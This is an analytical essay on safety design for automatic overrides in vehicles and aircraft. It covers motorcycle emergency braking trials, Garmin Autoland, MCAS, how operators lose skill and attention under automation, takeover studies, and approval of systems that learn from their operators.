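Regulators want both stronger automatic braking and fewer false activations. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, issued on 24 November 2026, proposes giving major manufacturers until September 2031 to meet a standard that requires braking systems to work at up to 90 mph. The agency says that model year 2025 vehicles still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it asks for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic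 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Neither investigation compares the alleged crashes with the ones the same systems prevented, so the figures can't show that drivers would be safer without automatic braking.

### Why braking a motorcycle is different

Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision in a car, but on a motorcycle it can cause a fall even on an empty road. The rider has no seat belt, so when the motorcycle slows, the rider's upper body keeps moving forward and the arms push against the handlebar, which also steers. A rider who expects the braking tenses up beforehand and pushes evenly, but an unprepared rider may turn the handlebar by accident or lose balance. In a bend, the tyres also have less grip to spare for braking.

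The ABRAM project's *Autonomous emergency braking* (2014) describes an early trial of gentle braking with 16 riders travelling at 40 km/h on a straight track. Each rider experienced 12 automatic decelerations of 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²) at random times. The riders needed very little effort to keep control, and those who felt mild anxiety usually felt less after several activations.

In *Tolerability of Unexpected Autonomous Emergency Braking Maneuvers on Motorcycles*, Merkel, Pleß and colleagues looked for the highest deceleration an unprepared rider could handle. Testing this directly would have been too dangerous, so riding instructors first tried progressively harder braking and judged what an average rider could manage. They accepted up to 5 m/s² when the braking built up quickly and then stayed constant. Eighteen ordinary riders then followed a dummy car at 70 km/h until the car and their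 motorcycle suddenly braked at the same moment. Merkel and colleagues measured how long each rider took to become ready for full braking.

They propose that the motorcycle should brake moderately until the rider is ready and then increase to 7 m/s². For quick, constant braking, they calculate the speed lost in the 1.65 seconds that unassisted riders needed to react:

1.48 + (1.65 − 0.57) × 7 = 9.04 m/s

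The last column of the table applies this calculation to the other kinds of braking.

| Automatic braking | Time until the rider is ready | Speed lost by then | Calculated speed lost after 1.65 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick build-up, then constant | 0.57 s | 1.48 m/s | 9.04 m/s (33 km/h) |
| Gradual increase | 1.04 s | 1.69 m/s | 5.96 m/s (21 km/h) |
| Short pulse | 1.37 s | 0.77 m/s | 2.73 m/s (10 km/h) |
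| None | 1.65 s | 0.57 m/s | 0.57 m/s (2 km/h) |

For a motorcycle that starts at 70 km/h, losing 33 km/h removes about 70% of its kinetic energy, so the potential benefit is large. But the table is based on only 19 braking manoeuvres, four or five of each kind, and nobody tested the increase to 7 m/s² on these riders. The times also measure different things. With constant or gradually increasing braking, a rider counts as ready once their body has stopped pitching forward, while in the other two cases they count as ready once they brake or pull the clutch. People can brace themselves by reflex before they understand what is happening, so a rider probably needs longer than 0.57 seconds to be ready for an emergency.

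The trial also provides little evidence about false activations, because the car ahead gave every rider a good reason for the braking. Huertas-Leyva, Savino and Baldanzini (2023) came closer to testing them in *Testing the acceptability of motorcycle-AEB system*. Twenty riders circled a test track on a scooter while an operator triggered braking of 3 to 5 m/s² by remote control, without any obstacle. When riders didn't know when the braking would come, their upper bodies pitched forward at a peak speed 0.2 to 0.8 radians (11 to 44 degrees) per second higher than when they knew, and they took longer to regain their balance.

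Riders in the ABRAM trial became less anxious with practice, but their bodies didn't respond any better to later activations than to earlier ones, so feeling calmer doesn't mean they had more control. It could be a serious mistake for an adaptive system to brake harder because its rider now seems relaxed.

Huertas-Leyva and colleagues report no notable dangerous event, even though half of the unannounced activations in the main sessions came during lane changes. With two unannounced activations in each of four sessions, the 20 riders would have experienced about 160. If the activations were independent, zero falls in 160 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 50, which would be far too high for a product. The scooter also had two front wheels for stability, and riders were told to stay below 45 km/h. These trials justify further development, but not strong automatic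 braking on ordinary motorcycles in traffic. A needless override is more dangerous on two wheels, so the system should also act only on stronger evidence.

### Autoland: a wrong diagnosis that helped

Garmin Autoland is a fixed system that can land certain small aircraft if the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control with a synthetic voice and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

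Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Thin air at that height can make a pilot confused and then unconscious, so an automatic descent and landing is a reasonable response. But both pilots had put on oxygen masks and neither was incapacitated, even though the system's automatic radio message told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated.

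The pilots could have pressed the autopilot disconnect button. They decided to leave the system on and monitor it because of the complex flying conditions, according to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The operator's statement mentioned icing, mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure and the all-or-nothing design of Garmin's emergency functions. According to Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, the aircraft landed safely near Denver and flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, where the air is thick enough to fly without a pressurised cabin.

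These accounts rely on statements from the operator, Garmin and the US aviation regulator rather than a completed accident investigation. In an early statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the regulator said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, but did not say who had activated the system.

The pilots might well have landed safely by themselves, so this was probably not a rescue like the recovery of an unconscious F-16 pilot. But the system was still useful despite being wrong about the pilots' condition, because it was right about the cabin pressure, its plan was safe whether or not they were conscious, and they knew what it was doing. An override is much less risky if it doesn't depend on correctly diagnosing the operator.

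### Limiting what a false reading can do

Independent sensors are the most obvious safeguard, as MCAS shows. But requiring two sensors to agree makes a system miss more real hazards. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 2% of real obstacles and each report a phantom obstacle in 1% of difficult scenes. If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both detect something, phantom braking falls to 0.01% of those scenes, but the car misses almost 4% of real obstacles. This is a real drawback for emergency braking, but it mattered little for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Engineers must also test the software that compares the sensors. On Qantas 72, false values from one of the three units got past a filter designed to reject them.

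Sensors will sometimes fail anyway, so designers should also limit the system's authority. A sensible limit lets an operator counteract the system's action without understanding its cause. Boeing's redesign of MCAS follows this principle, and the Qantas pilots benefited from something similar once the false command ended. The right limit depends on the machine. Briefly losing 5 mph is tolerable in most traffic, but the same braking force could be too much for a rider leaning into a bend.

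The limit has to cover repeated actions as well as single ones. MCAS began a new cycle after each correction by the pilots, even though the correction was evidence that something was wrong. The Lion Air pilots had to correct it about 20 times. The case for letting a persistent operator win applies here too. After one or two corrections, such a system should stop and stay off until the pilot turns it back on or the sensors agree.

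A graded response helps when the data are doubtful. The motorcycle research suggests braking moderately at first and fully only when the rider is ready, which also gives the sensors about half a second more to confirm the obstacle. But the first stage has to be strong enough to be useful. In Merkel and colleagues' trial, riders took much longer to get ready after a short braking pulse than under constant braking. The Autoland pilots might also have liked a middle option, such as keeping the automatic descent but choosing the airport themselves.

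### Announcing an override and ending it

The operator needs to know that the system has taken control and why. The Lion Air pilots had several alarms but no message that an automatic system was moving the tail. A message such as "nose down: left sensor shows stall" would have given them something to check. A driver has no time to read a message while the car is braking automatically, so the explanation has to come afterwards. According to NHTSA, many Honda owners reported that dealers either couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A stored message with a picture of the supposed obstacle would help settle such disputes.

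There should also be one obvious way to disconnect the system, and it should disconnect nothing else. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS, but pilots had to recognise that the problem called for them, and the switches also disabled the electric trim. In Ethiopia, the crew therefore had to choose between a system that was pushing the nose down and a hand wheel they couldn't turn. If they could have switched off MCAS alone, they could have used the electric trim to move the stabiliser back. The system should also stay disconnected when power is restored to another function.

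The system should end an override by itself only when the vehicle is within safe limits, the controls are near their normal positions and the operator is ready. Autoland meets this standard by stopping the aircraft on the runway. MCAS could stop with the tail still out of position, so the pilots got back an aircraft that needed immediate correction. In the motorcycle trial, the rider's upper body swung back and pulled on the handlebar when a short braking pulse ended, so the system should release a motorcycle's brakes gradually.

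When an operator deliberately cancels the override, the system should give control back at once, even if the machine is not yet stable. If the override is causing the instability, waiting for stability would mean never giving control back. The Lion Air pilots, for example, needed to stop MCAS because the aircraft was not stable. After a cancellation, the system should also help to undo whatever it has changed.

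### When the cancel function is dangerous

Operators can also cancel an override that would have saved them. Suppose that a fraction w of overrides are wrong and would cause an accident, and that the rest are right and would prevent one. If operators cancel 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, the cancel function prevents more accidents than it causes when

0.9w > 0.02(1 − w)

which is true if w is above about 2.2%. If one override in 100 is wrong, every 10,000 overrides include 90 accidents that operators prevent by cancelling and 198 that they cause. If one in ten is wrong, they prevent 900 and cause 180.

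Even for very reliable systems, it seems better to keep the cancel function and make mistaken cancellations rarer, because nobody knows w in advance. Boeing didn't expect MCAS to fail as it did, and the Qantas fault appeared once in 28 million hours. When an unexpected fault occurs, it can affect every activation on that flight, as it did for Lion Air.

One way to prevent accidental cancellation is to avoid cancel signals that people can give involuntarily. A rider thrown forward by sudden braking might twist the throttle, so in both motorcycle trials with stronger braking the equipment prevented accidental acceleration. If the throttle also cancelled the braking, the braking could cancel itself by throwing the rider forward. Cars that cancel braking when the driver presses the accelerator firmly have a similar weakness, because a panicking driver may press the wrong pedal. Auto GCAS avoids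 this problem by requiring a dedicated switch or a strong push.

It is harder to handle an operator who cancels deliberately but whose judgement is impaired. If the King Air pilots had not put on their masks in time, lack of oxygen might have made them feel confident while they were becoming unable to fly. Pressing the disconnect button in that state would have been a mistake, although it would have been a legitimate choice with masks on. The aircraft can measure cabin pressure, but that doesn't show whether the pilots are getting enough oxygen.

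One compromise is to let the operator cancel immediately but ask for a simple response soon afterwards, such as entering a new altitude. If none comes and the danger remains, the system intervenes again. This suits a slow emergency such as a loss of pressure, where the operator has minutes to respond, but would be useless two seconds before a collision. If the danger were a false reading, the system could also keep overriding the operator, as MCAS did, so any response from the operator, even an imperfect one, should end the cycle.

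### Faults that personalisation could add

The following faults are hypothetical. There is no known case of a learned profile causing a wrong override in an aircraft, car or motorcycle, which is unsurprising because so few products let a profile control anything.

An adaptive co-pilot could repeat the original flaw of MCAS, reliance on a single sensor, in a less visible form. Suppose a car has two independent cameras and a radar, but judges whether the driver is behaving abnormally by comparing their readings with a single stored profile. All three sensors can show the driver drifting towards the next lane, and the car can still be wrong about whether the driver intends to. The profile is effectively the only source of evidence about what the operator wants, and adding cameras doesn't provide another. The operator's current input does, which is a good reason not to let the profile alone override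 it.

False overrides could also corrupt the profile. Suppose a car brakes for a harmless metal sign on the driver's commute, and every morning for a week the driver presses the accelerator to cancel the braking. The driver only wants the car to ignore the sign, but a system that learns from repeated interventions might infer that the driver doesn't want automatic braking at that place. If a stationary vehicle is behind the sign the following week, the car brakes late. An intervention during an emergency override should therefore go to engineers as a possible fault report, not into the profile as a preference.

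Third, the system may learn the wrong baseline for the operator's condition. If it records slow steering corrections as normal for a driver who is often tired, it may fail to detect that the driver has fallen asleep. A system that has learned from an unusually precise driver may mistake an arm injury for incapacity and take over from someone who is fully alert. Lending the vehicle to another person could immediately cause either error. On a motorcycle, a braking profile suited to an experienced rider could throw a beginner forward, even if the sensors and brakes work properly.

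The simplest protection is to keep the profile out of the emergency functions as far as possible. A car can learn that its driver likes to slow down early for a bend without changing when it brakes for a pedestrian, and a motorcycle can learn its rider's gear changes without changing how hard it may brake when the rider is unprepared. If designers use a profile in an emergency function, they could let it make the action gentler or the warning earlier, within fixed limits that are the same for every operator. Personalisation would then bring less benefit, but a bad profile would cause discomfort more often than danger.

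## Keeping the operator able to supervise

Even if the profile can't affect the emergency functions, the operator still has to notice when the system is wrong and take over competently. Automation can make both harder, as Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators then face the hardest situations with less practice and less knowledge of what is happening than if they had been in control all along.

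Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An adaptive co-pilot is supposed to become such a system, because each correction the operator makes should make the next one less necessary. But almost all the evidence on how operators lose their abilities comes from systems that don't learn from the operator, so applying it to adaptive co-pilots is partly guesswork.

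### Less practice

Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness.

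*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews evidence that recent practice matters. In a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total flying experience did. In a driving experiment, *Highly automated driving*, the distance people drove per year was the only measure of driving experience that predicted whether they succeeded in a critical takeover. People who drive a lot may differ in other ways, but both results suggest that old experience is a poor substitute for recent practice.

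According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research in aviation shows that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Practising with the controls may therefore not be enough, since it may only maintain the skill least at risk.

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several reasons for doubt. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The result is a reason to look for skill loss in other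 fields, but not a good estimate of how large that loss is.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that after nine months with an AI planning tool, at least three radiotherapy planners felt slower and less proficient at manual planning than a year earlier. These are the impressions of a few people. One colleague argued for time to practise manually.

Gan and Gan also offer an economic explanation of why organisations may let skills decline. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation pays for its staff to practise. Practice adds less while a better checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. In a numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker finds 86.8% of errors when the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because the staff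 have stopped practising. These figures depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't data from a real organisation, but the incentive is plausible, and it also applies to a driver, who has less reason to drive without a co-pilot as the co-pilot improves.

### Less attention

People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. People also need time to understand the current situation. Plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over, while a driver who looks up from a phone has only a few seconds.

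The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT studied 29 drivers for four weeks in cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls steering and speed but doesn't learn from its driver. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the second two weeks than in the first two. The third group was inattentive from the start and was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Some drivers may have turned on Pilot Assist because they wanted to use their phones, so the system may not have caused all of the inattention.

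Attention warnings are of limited help because drivers can learn to respond to them without necessarily watching the road. In a second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. According to IIHS, many soon learned the timing of the warnings.

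Inattention can be fatal. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in partial automation mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. It blamed one crash on the driver being distracted, probably by a phone, as a result of relying too much on the hands-free system. The system had also allowed the driver to go about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. NTSB (2026) also lists alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues in these investigations.

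### Trust and over-reliance

Even skilled, attentive operators can defer to the machine when it is wrong. Gan and Gan cite earlier research showing that people with an imperfect decision aid miss problems it doesn't flag and follow its bad advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. The goal is therefore for operators to trust the system as much as its abilities warrant. The best-studied example is Auto GCAS, the fixed system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground.

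Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. The pilots trusted it mainly because it didn't activate needlessly. To decide when it should act, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, this led to a rule that the system acts when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to react. Pilots reported that it never pulled up sooner than they would have.

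It also helped that the pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests, and that its recovery manoeuvre is similar to the one pilots learn in training. The display helped too. Two arrows move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of activation, so the takeover doesn't surprise the pilot. Koltai and colleagues add a social reason. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some trusted the system before flying it because they thought its developers were competent.

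The two papers appear to draw on the same 15 pilots, so they aren't independent evidence. Test pilots also help to develop the system and know far more about it than most users. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the system's first years of use. They concluded that the pilots generally trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, attributed faults to hardware problems, and trusted the system more as it saved lives.

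Trust can also change how people fly. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. They also worry that the arrows, which make the system easier to understand, could make this misuse easier by showing pilots exactly how close they are to the limit. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations.

Experience may offer some protection against complacency. Members of the same research group later compared F-16 pilots with different numbers of flight hours. Novices trusted Auto GCAS as much as experienced pilots did, but their questionnaire answers showed more potential for complacency. The questionnaire measured attitudes, not behaviour in the cockpit, but the result suggests that asking operators how much they trust a system isn't enough to tell whether they are still prepared for it to fail.

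Adaptation may lead operators to trust a co-pilot more than they should. A car that takes bends the way its driver likes probably feels competent in general, but learning the driver's cornering preferences doesn't improve its ability to detect a stationary truck.

### Confusion about modes and learned behaviour

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one state but it is in another. The Porsche cruise control, for example, resumes by itself after the driver accelerates but not after the driver brakes. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian and forgets this difference may wrongly expect the car to slow down for the next bend.

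Some system states are hard to notice, even for trained crews. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a DC-9 wind shear warning that the designers had suppressed for seven seconds while the wing flaps were moving. In July 1994 an aircraft crashed at Charlotte after meeting severe wind shear at 275 feet while its flaps were moving. The absence of a warning seems reassuring to a pilot who doesn't know that the warning is temporarily off. MITRE describes such gaps between designers' and pilots' understanding of a system as a general problem.

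An operator can close this gap in a fixed system by studying the manual. Learning reopens it, because the same mode can behave differently from one month to the next. For example, the dashboard light for cruise control doesn't show that the car now enters a certain bend 8 km/h faster than it did in March.

The participants in the Porsche simulator study met a mild version of this problem, because nothing told them why the car was departing from the set speed. Schwager and colleagues report that several drivers preferred the adaptive system's speeds but rated it lower overall than the ordinary system, mainly because of this lack of explanation. They had used the adaptive system for only about ten minutes, so it is unclear whether they would have got used to the lack of explanation over a few months. If they had, that might have been worse for safety.

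Learning could also hide faults. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Suppose a car's brakes gradually wear out and its driver starts braking earlier. A system that learned this as a preference would brake earlier too, and the driver would lose one of the signs that the brakes need attention. This possibility is a good reason to compare changes in the driver's profile with data about the vehicle's condition.

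An operator's expectations can also cause problems when they use a system that hasn't adapted to them. A driver whose car has learned to slow down early for a roundabout may stop thinking about that roundabout. In a rental car, or after a profile reset, the system will behave as it did when it was new, but the driver will no longer be in the habit of correcting it.

### What takeover studies measure

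Takeover studies show how these problems combine when an operator has to act. The usual measure is takeover time, which runs from the system's request to the driver's first deliberate response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Results from simulators and real cars can also differ substantially.

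Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied how much time drivers have left after they respond to a request to take over. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each took over nine times from an automated car driving at 100 km/h. They did memory tasks of varying difficulty while the car drove in light to dense traffic. Each request came 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, and the drivers then had to change lanes.

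Every driver avoided a collision, but they braked harder and felt less safe in denser traffic. They did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first response. The researchers therefore propose adding 6.35 seconds to a driver's predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds' notice, and one predicted to need 5 seconds would get 10.30.

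More notice probably helps, but the experiment is weaker evidence for these particular margins than it seems. Every driver had 7 seconds' notice, so only those who responded within 1 or 2 seconds had 5 or 6 left. They may have done well because they were alert or skilled, and a slow driver given the same margin might not do as well. Nobody drove with the proposed system. Its margins matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds did, but those preferences came from the same experiment.

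How quickly an operator first responds also predicts little about the rest of the takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews findings that drivers who understand the situation better don't always take over faster or more safely. Mental load and spare mental capacity seem to matter more.

The largest recent study on real roads, Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), supports looking beyond the first response. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed under supervision, and analysed the 6,206 in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another car. In 65.6% of those with a braking or steering action, the driver started to act before the system switched off. The median time between the two was 0.08 seconds.

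The danger often grew after the driver took over. Time-to-collision is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

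This is partly a matter of physics. If the gap is s metres and is closing at c metres per second, time-to-collision rises only when the closing speed is falling faster than c²/s. A driver can therefore be braking hard enough to avoid a collision even though time-to-collision falls at first. With a gap of 30 m closing at 10 m/s, time-to-collision is 3 seconds and the threshold is 100/30, or about 3.3 m/s². If the car in front keeps a steady speed and the driver brakes at a constant 2 m/s², time-to-collision falls for almost three seconds, to about 2.2 seconds. By then the lower closing speed has brought the threshold down to 2 m/s², so time-to-collision starts to rise, and the gap stops closing with 5 m to spare.

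Drivers tend to step in when a situation is already deteriorating, so the figures don't show that they made things worse by taking over, or that the system would have done better. A takeover continues after the driver touches the brake, so a designer who measures only response time will miss its most dangerous part.

### Why the intervention rate is ambiguous

Most takeover experiments begin with a request to take over, so the researchers know when the driver should respond. In everyday use, the main evidence an adaptive co-pilot gets is how often the operator corrects it. That rate is how often the system does something the operator would object to, multiplied by the share of those occasions on which the operator notices and acts.

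A car that learns from its driver's interventions learns what the driver wants as long as the driver keeps watching the road. If the driver starts answering messages, say in the second week, the car learns little from them.

| Driver | Week | Objectionable actions by the car | Share corrected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
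| Ben | 10 | 20 | 15% | 3 |

Both intervention rates fall by 75%, so a manufacturer that counted only interventions would judge the two profiles equally successful and might even give both cars more authority.

A planned handback can reveal differences between the two drivers. In week 10, on a straight, dry road with little traffic, each car announces that it will return control in 7 seconds. Ana is ready after 1.5 seconds, checks her mirrors and holds her speed. Ben is ready after 5 seconds and brakes sharply because he hasn't noticed that the car ahead is well clear. At 100 km/h, his car travels about 97 m further than hers before its driver is ready.

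One handback isn't enough to judge an operator, since Ana might be looking at a road sign when the request comes. Several would show a pattern, but Ben could learn to respond quickly to the chime while ignoring the road the rest of the time, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. He would find it harder to fake good driving in the seconds that follow. A handback also doesn't show whether an operator likes the profile, because someone resigned to a bad one may still be perfectly alert, so the simplest way to find out is to ask.

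### A practical programme

Five measures could help keep an operator competent: notices when the system's behaviour changes, regular manual operation, attention monitoring, practice at taking back control, and slower adaptation by the system. All have some supporting evidence, but nobody appears to have tested them together in a system that learns from its operator.

**Notices of changed behaviour.** The best evidence for these notices is that the Porsche participants asked for an icon or short text and the test pilots appreciated the arrows in Auto GCAS. This shows that operators want to know what the system is about to do, but not that knowing helps them take over. A useful notice would give the change and its cause, such as "74 km/h here, learned from your last three drives". It should appear before the bend the first few times and then only in a summary after the drive, since drivers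 will stop reading a message that appears every day. If the system can take control in an emergency, designers should also check whether operators use the notices to get closer to the limits.

**Regular manual operation.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and the studies of pilots' recent practice support the idea. Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. These rules check practice and proficiency only at fixed intervals; reactor operators, for example, take an operating test once a year. A co-pilot could track practice and proficiency continuously by recording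 when the operator is in control and comparing their performance over time.

Nobody has established how much practice a driver needs. One manual commute a week seems a reasonable starting point, but the amount should depend on the results. Waiting until an operator's skill has visibly declined is risky because retraining takes time. In one of Gan and Gan's calculations, an organisation that loses 10% of its skill in each period, and whose new training takes four periods to have any effect, must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs. Manual driving on easy roads does little to maintain the ability to diagnose faults, so pilots, at least, need simulator sessions as well. Bainbridge points out that no simulator can reproduce unknown faults and recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

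**Attention monitoring.** The Volvo and Tesla studies show why some monitoring is necessary and why a nudge of the wheel is weak evidence of attention. The NTSB has called for better systems to detect distraction. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better at detecting when they look away from the road, but it can't detect a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

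How the system shares control may also affect attention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose systems switch off when they try to steer are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering. People who buy different cars may differ in other ways, but the finding gives some support for letting operators make small corrections without switching the system off.

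**Practised handbacks.** *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* concludes that people take over faster as they gain experience with automated driving, so practice probably helps. The system should announce practice handbacks as planned exercises. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The exercises should take place in easy conditions, and the system should stay in control until the operator confirms they have taken over. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* describes a similar proposal for aircraft, where the autopilot would need the pilot's acknowledgement before disengaging instead of warning them afterwards.

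This rule should apply only when the system initiates the change, because an operator who grabs the controls needs them immediately. Wang and Zhou's results also suggest that collision avoidance should keep working for several seconds after any takeover. In the cases where the gap was still closing, the median time for the danger to pass was about two seconds, but in roughly a quarter of them it took more than five.

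**Slower adaptation.** Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions, it must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The same should apply to how fast a profile changes. Schwager and colleagues also recommend learning only from interventions that are consistent over several drives, though mainly to keep out mistakes. There seems to be no experiment comparing how well operators understand the system or take over from it under fast and slow learning, so this is the least tested of the five measures.

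Slowing adaptation by limiting the size of each change can make the changes harder to notice. For a driver who wants 80 km/h where the car drives at 70, the Porsche algorithm reaches 77.5 km/h after two drives. With a limit of 2 km/h per drive, the car would need four drives to get that close, at 72, 74, 76 and 78 km/h. The driver may not notice any of these small steps, and could also miss a change in the wrong direction.

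Making changes less often is probably better than making them smaller. A car could collect interventions for a week, then apply all the changes at once and list them for the driver. The system would behave predictably between updates, and the driver would know when to pay particular attention. However, the car would keep using a profile the driver had already corrected until the next update, which would annoy some people. A command to apply a single change immediately would solve most of that problem, and the driver would know about the change because they had asked for it.

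## Approving, updating and investigating a system that keeps learning

A weekly list of changes helps a driver keep track of an adaptive co-pilot, but it doesn't settle whether the car is still the one the authorities approved. Approval covers a version that the manufacturer has tested, and a learning system starts to differ from that version on its first day with an operator. After a year, two cars that left the factory identical may take the same bend at different speeds, and nobody has tested either in its current state.

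Testing every possible state in advance is rarely feasible. A profile with 20 settings, each with five possible values, can take 5²⁰ forms, or about 95 trillion. Testing each setting at only its lowest and highest values would still require 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. One computer running a test per minute would need about two years. More computers would shorten this, but the most dangerous combination may include intermediate values, which these tests would miss.

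EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process. In an adaptive co-pilot, some of that data comes from the operator after approval. Under aviation standards, developers should also finish and document each phase before starting the next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that this approach suits machine learning poorly because its developers work in repeated cycles.

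### Four ways to approve a learning system

| Arrangement | What can change after approval | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning frozen before approval | Nothing, without a new approval | Tests of one version | The system can't adapt to its operator in use |
| Learning within approved ranges | Certain settings, within fixed limits | Proof that every permitted combination is safe | Safe ranges may be too narrow to be useful |
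| Periodic reviewed updates | Whatever the reviewer accepts | Tests before each update and monitoring after it | Nobody can examine every operator's profile closely |
| Unrestricted learning in use | Anything, at any time | Proof that the learning process stays safe, or a separate safeguard | There is no generally accepted way to provide the proof |

According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), EASA's current aviation guidance and a draft industry standard, ED-324, address models that developers train off-line on labelled examples. Engineers then transfer the trained model to the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves the same way. The description they work from leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which the model would need in order to keep learning.

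Fixing a neural network's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. If the network receives the driver's last 50 interventions as an input, it will behave differently for each driver. An approval that relies on fixed weights therefore has to fix this history too, or the tests have to cover the histories that the network might receive.

Learning within approved ranges works best when each setting has one clearly dangerous direction. If a shorter following distance is always riskier, a test of the shortest permitted distance covers the others. It works less well when settings interact. The lane-keeping controller of Kim and colleagues aims for an offset of a + bκ from the lane centre, where a and b are settings and κ is the road's curvature. If the approval allows a up to 0.3 m and b up to 30 m², the offset is at most 0.3 m on a straight road but can reach 0.55 m in a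 bend with a radius of 120 m. The approval therefore has to limit the offset itself as well as the two settings.

Periodic updates allow larger changes, but accident records can't show that one person's profile is safe. If cars travel n kilometres without a particular kind of accident, the true rate is probably below 3/n per kilometre. To show a rate below one per million kilometres, they would have to travel 3 million kilometres without one. A driver who covers 1,000 km a month would need 250 years. A fleet of 3,000 such drivers could cover the distance in a month, but with 3,000 different profiles. Their record would be evidence about the procedure that produces the profiles, so a reviewer should mainly examine that procedure.

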